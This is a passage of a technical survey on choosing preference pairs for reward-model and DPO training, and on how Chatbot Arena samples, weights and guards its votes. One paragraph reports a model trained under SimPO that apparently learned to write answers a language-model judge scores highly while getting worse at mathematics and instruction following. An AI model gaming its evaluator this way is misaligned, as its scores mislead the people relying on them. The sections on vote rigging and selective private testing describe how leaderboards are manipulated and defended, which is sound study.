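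If three reward models all give a clip a 50% chance of beating another, their predictions agree. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the comparisons collected so far haven't established how likely the clip is to win, so having a person compare this pair should improve the models more.

The results did not fully support this reasoning. In ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method at a time, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful a person's judgment of each pair would be. *B-Pref* (2021), which compared selection rules using a simulated teacher, suggests, however, that high-uncertainty pairs give the reward model a lot of information. A master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*,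 investigated the mixed 2017 results and found that any advantage over random pairs depends heavily on the environment and the task.

### One pair from 30 responses

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine selection rules on language models. Their system handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
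2. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks estimates the reward of each response. The average of the 20 estimates is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A language model, Qwen3-235B, scores both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The one with the higher average is the preferred response.
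5. The ensemble trains on the new comparisons before the next 64 prompts.

The 20 networks all use features from an existing reward model, which helps them distinguish good responses from bad ones early on. A developer working in a field without such a model might get worse estimates.

The selection rules use a plausible range for each reward, which is the prediction plus or minus one or two times the uncertainty. An invented example with four responses shows how the rules differ.

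| Response | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.7 |

- Random selection is equally likely to pick any of the six pairs.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose result is most uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 31% to 98%, the widest range of any pair, so it picks C and D.
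- Double Thompson Sampling draws a random value from each range and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws again for the second response. C and D can never come top, so it normally picks A and B. If the draws keep producing the same response, it eventually picks the second one at random.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance against its most dangerous rival, and pairs it with that rival. Here these are A and B.
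- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling also makes two random draws, but takes the highest response from one and the lowest from the other. It picks A and D nearly four times in five.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. It picks A and C, because C might be even worse than D.

InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. Melikidze and colleagues designed the other two rules around an earlier finding that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

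### Results for two kinds of training

Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each set of comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognise the better response. They also used each set to train a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a reward model. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the model's starting point. They tested each language model on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

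The table also includes two simpler methods. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and labels the larger model's response as better, so it needs no judge.

| Rule | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
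|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

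Before this training, the language model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB raised that score by more than 2.5 times as much as random pairs did, while all three bandit rules did worse than random pairs. The two large-gap rules also produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000.

About half of the gain from Double Reverse Thompson Sampling came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Without that benchmark, the mean gain is 0.083 for Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for Double Thompson Sampling, so the three methods rank in the same order. The large-gap rules also clearly outperformed random pairs on three other collections of prompts, one of which included the original set.

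The evidence is much weaker for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, and by that standard InfoMax is level with random selection. DeltaUCB leads random selection by 0.061, but its average gain was only 0.282 when the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling averaged 0.277, and random selection's single result was 0.278.

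Tuning may explain part of this drop. The researchers tried 12 settings for each adaptive rule and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2 itself, whereas random selection had no settings to tune. Given the variation between seeds, picking the best of 12 equally good settings would raise the score by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by luck. DeltaUCB also beat random pairs by 0.02 to 0.04 on the other prompt collections, so it may have a small real advantage. The saving in comparisons was also smaller, since reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

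### The best response and the most instructive pair

Melikidze and colleagues argue that the bandit rules fail because they are good at their original task, finding the best response. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB therefore tend to compare two excellent responses. In the table, the responses rejected under these rules score higher than those preferred under random selection. Comparing two excellent responses helps to identify the best one, but the researchers think it gives a weak and noisy training signal.

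The way DPO works makes this plausible. For each pair, it minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When training starts, π equals π₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero for every pair, and a narrow win has the same weight as an overwhelming one. Most differences between an excellent response and a poor one are probably related to quality, but when both responses are excellent, DPO may mainly teach the model incidental differences in wording.

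This seems to conflict with the p(1 − p) formula behind adaptive Swiss pairing, which favours close contests. But DPO learns from more than the verdict. It also uses the pair as an example of what to write and what to avoid, which can be useful even when the verdict is known in advance. DeltaQwen, the extreme case, used no judgments and had the highest mean gain after DPO, but its reward model was far worse than the one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models.

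A further experiment supports the large-gap explanation. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling gave a gain of 0.112 after DPO when all 30 models supplied responses. The gain fell to 0.017 with only the 15 largest models, but was 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. The method depends on having some bad responses to choose from, so it may help less when developers generate all their candidates with one strong model.

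### Other training algorithms

If pairs of two strong responses were bad training data in themselves, they should also fail with algorithms other than DPO. Melikidze and colleagues tested two, IPO and SimPO, which learn from the same kind of pairs but use different formulas. The second number in each cell leaves out AlpacaEval 2.

| Rule | Mean gain with IPO | Mean gain with SimPO |
|---|---|---|
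| Random | +0.123 / +0.027 | +0.166 / +0.057 |
| InfoMax | −0.264 / −0.324 | +0.013 / +0.005 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.128 / +0.012 | +0.103 / −0.041 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.007 / +0.005 | +0.007 / +0.003 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | +0.158 / +0.064 | +0.181 / +0.070 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.126 / +0.057 | +0.175 / +0.064 |

Random pairs did much better here than with DPO. Under SimPO they came within 0.015 of the best rule in the table, which is about how much repeated SimPO runs varied. Double Thompson Sampling improved even more, from a gain of 0.023 under DPO to 0.128 under IPO, although its preferred and rejected responses were nearly equal in quality. Its poor result under DPO was therefore partly due to combining its data with DPO, and not only to the data itself.

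But almost all of that recovery came from AlpacaEval 2. Under SimPO, the model trained on Double Thompson Sampling's pairs got worse at mathematics and instruction following while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 0.536. It apparently learned to write answers that a language-model judge scores highly, without becoming more capable in other ways. On the remaining benchmarks, the large-gap rules still did best, though with SimPO their lead over random pairs was small.

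The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation either. MaxMinLCB and Double Thompson Sampling chose pairs with similar average scores, yet training on MaxMinLCB's data barely improved the model under any of the three algorithms. One possible reason is that Double Thompson Sampling's random draws produced more varied pairs.

Random selection and Double Thompson Sampling needed large datasets to reach their high scores under IPO and SimPO, whereas the large-gap rules got close to their best results with far fewer pairs. The choice of rule therefore still matters to a developer who can collect only a few thousand judgments.

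### The case for uncertain pairs

Other researchers report gains from choosing uncertain pairs, and their best evidence concerns reward models. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from a formula for the information in a set of comparisons:

Σ (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ p(1 − p)

The sum runs over the pairs. Each x is a list of numbers that describes a response, taken from the reward model's last hidden layer, and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the same as in Swiss pairing. The other factor is large when the two responses differ in many respects. A pair of almost identical responses has p close to 0.5 but adds almost nothing to the sum, because x₁ − x₂ is close to zero.

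The sum is a matrix, and Shen and colleagues choose the batch of pairs that makes its determinant as large as possible, a classical method called D-optimal design. This favours pairs whose two responses differ in ways the other pairs don't cover, but have only a moderate gap in reward. They compared it with other rules, such as choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, the largest predicted gaps or the most varied features. D-optimal selection did best with responses from three language models. Its reward models were better at ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and at picking the best of them. An existing reward model supplied both the training labels and the scores used to measure success.

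The conflict with Melikidze and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Shen and colleagues trained reward models, which large gaps helped only modestly, if at all, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Shen and colleagues also drew the candidates for each prompt from a single language model, so very large gaps were probably rarer in their data.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in the number of judgments needed. The system, built at Google DeepMind, generates 16 responses to each prompt and requests a judgment on the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from updating the language model after every 64 prompts rather than from choosing pairs, since the conventional version collects all its comparisons from the original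 model.

The same system trains the language model on the judged pair and also on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, which need no new judgment. A developer with a separate reward model can therefore use the judging budget on uncertain pairs and still train the language model on pairs with a large gap in estimated reward. Under DPO, the labelled pair has to serve both purposes.

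Uncertainty can also help with DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs that would change the language model in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered. In tests on summarisation and long question answering, it selected 50 pairs per round from 3,000 candidates, with a reward model as the judge. It generally beat random selection and two earlier active methods, one of which uses the predicted gap in reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with large predicted gaps help at first, because the predictions are often wrong, but mostly confirm the predictions once those are accurate. They also note that the differences between methods tend to shrink with larger models.

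Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, disagree with Melikidze and colleagues, arguing that weak responses are less informative than strong ones. They pair the response that looks best with a promising rival, and prove that the result improves steadily with more comparisons if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing strong candidates suits their goal, which is to choose the best response from a fixed set for each prompt, but the same pairs may not be best for teaching a language model to write.

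*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours hard pairs, and reports that training on a selected subset beat training on the full dataset in 88% of DPO comparisons. A pair is hard in this sense if the model being trained doesn't yet separate the two responses well. Such a pair can still have a large gap in quality, so the result doesn't contradict the case for large gaps.

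### When random pairs are good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection when a model generates its own pairs during DPO training. Its active method first picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. This method had no consistent advantage over random pairs on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each round of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. The judges were reward models and versions of GPT-5.

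This method looks for large gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but takes all its candidates from one model. Even its widest gaps may therefore be small, which would fit the poor result Melikidze and colleagues got from a pool of only large models. Instead, Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are varied enough for random selection to work well.

Active selection did help in one case, when training Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 points under one of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. This is a reason to consider active selection when training is unstable, even if it doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed.

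### Replacing the labelling model with people

Christiano and colleagues used human judges in some of their experiments, but models supplied the labels in all the language-model experiments described here. The savings are therefore estimates of what would happen if people judged as those models do.

These results may not hold when people do the judging. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data, and it was also one of the 30 models whose responses it scored. Some of the gaps it found may look smaller or reversed to people. Agreement should be higher when one response is plainly bad, which would favour the large-gap rules, and people can probably judge those pairs faster. But if the better response is obvious, a cheap model could label the pair, and the developer would be paying people unnecessarily.

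Uncertain pairs are more likely to need human judgment, but they may also take longer to read and lead to more mistakes. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the RLHF textbook of the same name) points out that the value of a comparison depends on who answers it as well as on the pair. If experts and crowdworkers differ in reliability, a rule that chooses the pair but not the annotator may send the hardest comparisons to the less reliable group.

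Differences in taste could also waste judgments. When people split evenly over a pair, a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% may keep choosing similar ones. If the rule instead selects pairs on which an ensemble's models disagree, it should eventually stop choosing these pairs, because all the models will predict about 50%. Nobody knows how many human judgments that would take for language-model responses.

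For a direct test, a developer could have people label 5,000 random pairs and 5,000 DeltaUCB pairs on the same prompts, then train a reward model and a DPO model on each set. At a dollar each, the labels would cost about $10,000. People should also judge the finished models, since a language-model judge could reward the same preferences that shaped the original selection rules.

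## Chatbot Arena: allocating and protecting public votes

Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard based on visitors' votes, is now called Arena. Visitors vote without pay, so the platform can collect far more comparisons than the experiments described so far. Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users in June. But the platform can't choose its judges or their questions. It controls only which two models answer each question and how much each vote counts in the ranking.

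### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor then votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers the site's first nine months, when about 90,000 visitors cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

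To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers, looking up facts as they went. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors overlooking factual errors. They also expect the visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, so the ranking reflects what those people ask and like.

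The platform fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and converts them to a chess-style scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Each score has a confidence interval. In the 2024 method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

### The 2024 sampling rule

Instead of sampling all 1,225 pairs of 50 models uniformly, Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

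σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ measures how variable its results are. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400.

To test the rule, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes and then drew simulated votes from the fitted model.

| What the votes estimate | Votes with random pairs | Votes with the adaptive rule | Saving |
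|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of all pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The saving is much smaller for the scores, probably because the rule treats each pair separately. Only votes between A and B directly measure how often A beats B, but A's Bradley-Terry score pools all of A's votes, so it matters less which opponents they came from. A leaderboard uses the scores, so the rule saves its operator very few votes.

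Choosing comparisons to improve the scores directly may work somewhat better than an Arena-style rule. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tried to narrow one model's confidence interval by adding 12 comparisons and filling in the results from the current scores. Averaged over seven datasets, their method narrowed the interval more than an Arena-style rule did, but both methods changed it by less than 1%.

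### How the platform samples now

Arena no longer describes its sampling in terms of the 2024 rule. According to its current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. The current page omits the example, but Arena may still follow the practice.

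Both adjustments are reasonable. A new model has no votes, and Arena's operators want at least 1,000 before they list a score. Showing strong models more often gives visitors better answers, which is also the aim of minimizing regret in dueling bandits. Arena also tests unreleased models, but every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

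Arena states that it reweights the votes so that its scores stay unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. Without this correction, the choice of pairs could affect which model ranks first.

### How the choice of pairs can change the ranking

In essay marking, adaptive pairing inflated the reported reliability. On a leaderboard, it can also change the order of the models, even with unlimited votes. This can't happen if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, because the win rates for every pair then fit the same set of scores. If it isn't, no single set of scores fits every pair, and the fitted scores are a compromise in which pairs with more votes have more influence.

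Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. No set of scores fits all three win rates.

| Share of votes on A–B, A–C and B–C | Leader in an ordinary fit | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | B | 0.15 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | A | 0.18 |

A overtakes B once the A–B pair gets more than 1.5 times as many votes as each of the other pairs. A platform could easily cause this by concentrating votes on close contests between its leading models. Visitors have the same preferences under both schedules, and more votes would only make each platform more confident in its own answer. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, warn of this problem for any fit that ignores unequal sampling.

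The remedy is to weight each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the platform selected that pair. The fit then minimises

Σ (1/P_t) × (−log q_t)

where P_t is the selection probability for vote t, and q_t is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the vote's actual result. In the second schedule, 600 of every 1,000 votes are on A–B, and each has a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The 200 votes on each of the other pairs have a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Every pair then has a total weight of 1,000, and B leads by 0.15 again.

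Weighting makes the ranking independent of the sampling schedule, but the Bradley-Terry model can still mispredict individual matchups. Here the corrected scores predict that B beats A 54% of the time, although A wins 60% of their matchups. B comes first because Bradley-Terry scores rank models in Borda order when every pair counts equally, and B's Borda score is 0.65 to A's 0.60. Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should come first would still disagree with this ranking.

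The correction also makes the scores noisier, because a careless vote on a rare pair counts for more than one on a common pair. It can't help with pairs that can never be selected, such as a retired model and one released a year later. Sargent and colleagues' theory therefore requires every pair to keep some minimum probability of selection.

### Votes between near-copies

Real votes do depart from the Bradley-Terry model, most clearly when the two models are related. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They classified each pair by how closely the models were related and added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

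P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s_i − s_j)))

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict.

| Relation between the models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

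An old idea from choice theory explains the pattern. Unrelated models differ in tone, length, layout and much else, and visitors disagree about which of these they like. Near-copies share most of their habits, so the few remaining differences decide the vote more consistently. A later set of votes from 2025 fits this explanation. Pairs of models with more similar wording also had more decisive votes, and once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording, knowing the models' family added little.

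The figure of 1.37 leaves out ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Including ties lowers the figure to about 1.2. The effects were in the same direction in the 2025 votes, but there were too few votes to establish each effect separately.

When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed, so this departure from the Bradley-Terry model alone is unlikely to cause large errors in the ranking. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions are a better guide for that lab, because the difference in their leaderboard scores will tend to understate the gap.

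### Adding a language-model judge

Even a platform with tens of millions of votes can have too few in a specialised category to rank models precisely. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the model with the highest score could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Among the top five models, the range of possible ranks averaged 27 places.

Sargent and colleagues propose supplementing the votes with predictions from a language-model judge. The platform has many prompts on which nobody has compared a given pair, and the judge can predict the result on all of them cheaply. Human votes then correct the judge's bias. For a single win rate, the method works roughly as follows:

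1. The judge predicts the winner on a large set of prompts without votes. Suppose it prefers A to B on 70% of them.
2. The platform compares the judge's predictions with people's choices on the prompts that do have votes. Suppose the judge favours A by 6 percentage points too much.
3. The estimate is 70 − 6, or 64%.

If the judge predicts people's choices well, the differences in the second step vary less than the votes, so the same precision requires fewer votes. Removing half the variance would roughly halve the number of votes needed, if there are plenty of prompts for the first step. The full method does this for all pairs at once and weights the corrections by inverse selection probability. It also relies less on the judge for pairs where the judge is inaccurate, so with enough data, adding the judge doesn't make the scores less precise overall.

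People give different answers to the same prompt, so no judge can predict every vote and make human voting unnecessary. Sargent and colleagues prove that this limits how far the platform can reduce human sampling. If a pair's chance of selection falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where four times as many votes halve the error.

Suppose a platform samples one pair so rarely that the pair has 1,000 of the first million votes and 2,000 of the first four million. Total votes have quadrupled but the pair's votes have only doubled, so the error in its win rate falls by about 29% instead of 50%. The estimate still improves, but more and more slowly compared with the rest of the leaderboard.

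The platform can still set a lower minimum if the judge is good. It can then show weak or expensive models less often without losing precision, which reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in Sargent and colleagues' simulations. Arena's savings would depend on how well a judge predicts its visitors' votes.

### Private testing

Weighting votes can't correct for a developer who tests many models and publishes only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested 10 over three months. The developers didn't have to publish the results of these tests. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

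Picking the highest of several scores favours models that scored well by luck. By a rough calculation, a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical models, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of votes, but that lead can move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

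Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena, as the platform was then called, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped. The difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from it.

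The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in quality. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is much closer to what random error alone would produce.

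Fresh votes after the release remove this kind of luck, because the developer can no longer choose between scores. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena now treats the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, though it doesn't specify how many.

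Private testing also lets a developer find the variant that Arena's visitors like best, and new votes don't remove this advantage. LMArena considers this useful, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead learn to please one group of voters. The Llama 4 release gave them some grounds for concern. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. A developer that wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release.

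Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, subject to its capacity.

### Unequal exposure and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers' models appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

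If the platform weights the votes correctly, showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores. But frequently shown models get narrower confidence intervals, and their developers get more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the value of Arena data by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with Arena-style prompts and a language model as the judge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human votes. The experiment therefore suggests that the data is valuable, but it doesn't measure how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

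Singh and colleagues wanted the platform to return to the 2024 sampling rule. That rule reduced the votes needed for the scores by only 5%, so its main advantage would be letting outsiders predict and check how often each model should appear.

The platform also decides when to retire models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena now publishes a list of every model it has retired.

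Retirement matters because models' scores depend on one another. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, from a public set of about 57,000 Arena votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models. Retiring a model is less drastic than deleting its history, because retirement stops new votes but doesn't have to erase the old ones. The result still shows how much a ranking can depend on which models are in the pool.

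### How few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place.

In the two votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on the fit. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. The visitors may have made mistakes, or the weaker models may have given better answers to those two prompts.

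The search targeted the most damaging votes, so removing two random votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader. The result mostly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. The leaderboard would have been more informative if it had reported a tie instead of putting either one first.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also measured how many changes it takes to make one model clearly better than another, so that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing their order. In the same Arena data, removing two votes reversed the models in 22nd and 23rd place, while removing 19 made the lower-ranked one clearly better. Confidence intervals therefore make a ranking more robust, but 19 is still a very small share of the 57,000 votes.

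Huang and colleagues found a much more robust ranking in MT-bench, where experts compare answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They credit the expert judges and better questions. MT-bench also had only six models, so larger gaps between them could explain part of the difference. Using a language model as the judge did not consistently make rankings more or less fragile.

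Proposals for improving Chatbot Arena include asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't help distinguish models, and checking the quality of votes. These changes would make each vote more informative, but the extra questions could put visitors off voting.

### Dishonest votes

A ranking that depends on a few votes is also easier to manipulate. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and Du found that adding a few hundred dishonest votes to about 1.7 million historical ones could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports a similar number, roughly a thousand, from a simulation of the site. Neither experiment affected the live leaderboard. The platform's operators told the second team that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

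Votes between two models can also change the rank of a third. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain this through the link between Bradley-Terry scores and Borda counting. A model's rank depends on its rivals' Borda scores as well as its own, and the rivals' scores change with their results against all other models.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, with 100 votes for each pair. A and B each win 50 of the votes between them. Against C, A wins 60 votes and B wins 61, so B leads A by 111 wins to 110. If two of B's votes against C had gone to C instead, B would have 109 wins and A would lead, even though A's own record would be unchanged.

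Honest votes have the same effect, which is how Bradley-Terry can rank models that have never been compared directly. Because of this effect, the platform can't protect a model's position by checking only the votes on comparisons that included that model.

Before the 2025 research, the platform already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for suspicious users. It then began adding logins and further tests that a visitor is human. The user checks compare a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a small test by Chiang and colleagues, the stricter setting flagged 13 of 25 users whose behaviour looked abnormal and one of 25 ordinary users. Such a check can reduce bad votes, but it will miss people who behave normally most of the time.

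Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, since honest votes should help some models and hurt others. They also recommend giving different groups of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one language can't dominate the ranking. The platform could stop developers from influencing the pool by refusing large numbers of similar models.

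Fleisig and colleagues tested another option, a version of the scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The largest boost a model could get from extra entries in the pool fell from 15 places to 8, but the average boost rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Some algorithms have proven guarantees even when part of the feedback is corrupt, but Arena relies mainly on controlling who can vote and how often.

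Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. Manipulating Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, should therefore take about 50 times as many dishonest votes as manipulating one with 100,000. Smaller categories are easier to manipulate, particularly where many models are nearly tied, as on the mathematics leaderboard.

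## A judge that may answer adversarially on close pairs

Besides controlling who can judge, a developer can choose a design that gives a good result even if the judge answers every close comparison in the most damaging way. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, worked out which designs do this, and Acharya and colleagues found others that need fewer comparisons.

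### What the judge may do

In this model, the judge always picks the better of two outputs if their true values differ by more than one unit, and may pick either otherwise. The developer can't see the values and doesn't need to know how large a unit is.

Ajtai and colleagues take the idea partly from psychology, where the "just noticeable difference" is the smallest gap between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. They also mention sport, where a biased referee can decide a close match but not a lopsided one. The model doesn't assume that errors on close pairs are random, so repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer may not help. Their designs compare each pair at most once.

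The judge's answers can be fixed before the tournament starts, or they can be reactive, meaning that each can depend on earlier matches. A judge with fixed answers may know the outputs and the design, but can't foresee random choices made during the tournament.

A language model has fixed answers if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Answers are also fixed in the statistical problem that led Acharya and colleagues to this model of a judge, which is to find the candidate distribution that best fits a sample of data. A standard test compares two candidates at a time and is reliable when one candidate's error is more than three times the other's. Because the sample never changes, the test always gives the same answer for the same pair. Annotators would be reactive if they could see the whole bracket and wanted to spoil the result.

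### Why no design can guarantee less than two units

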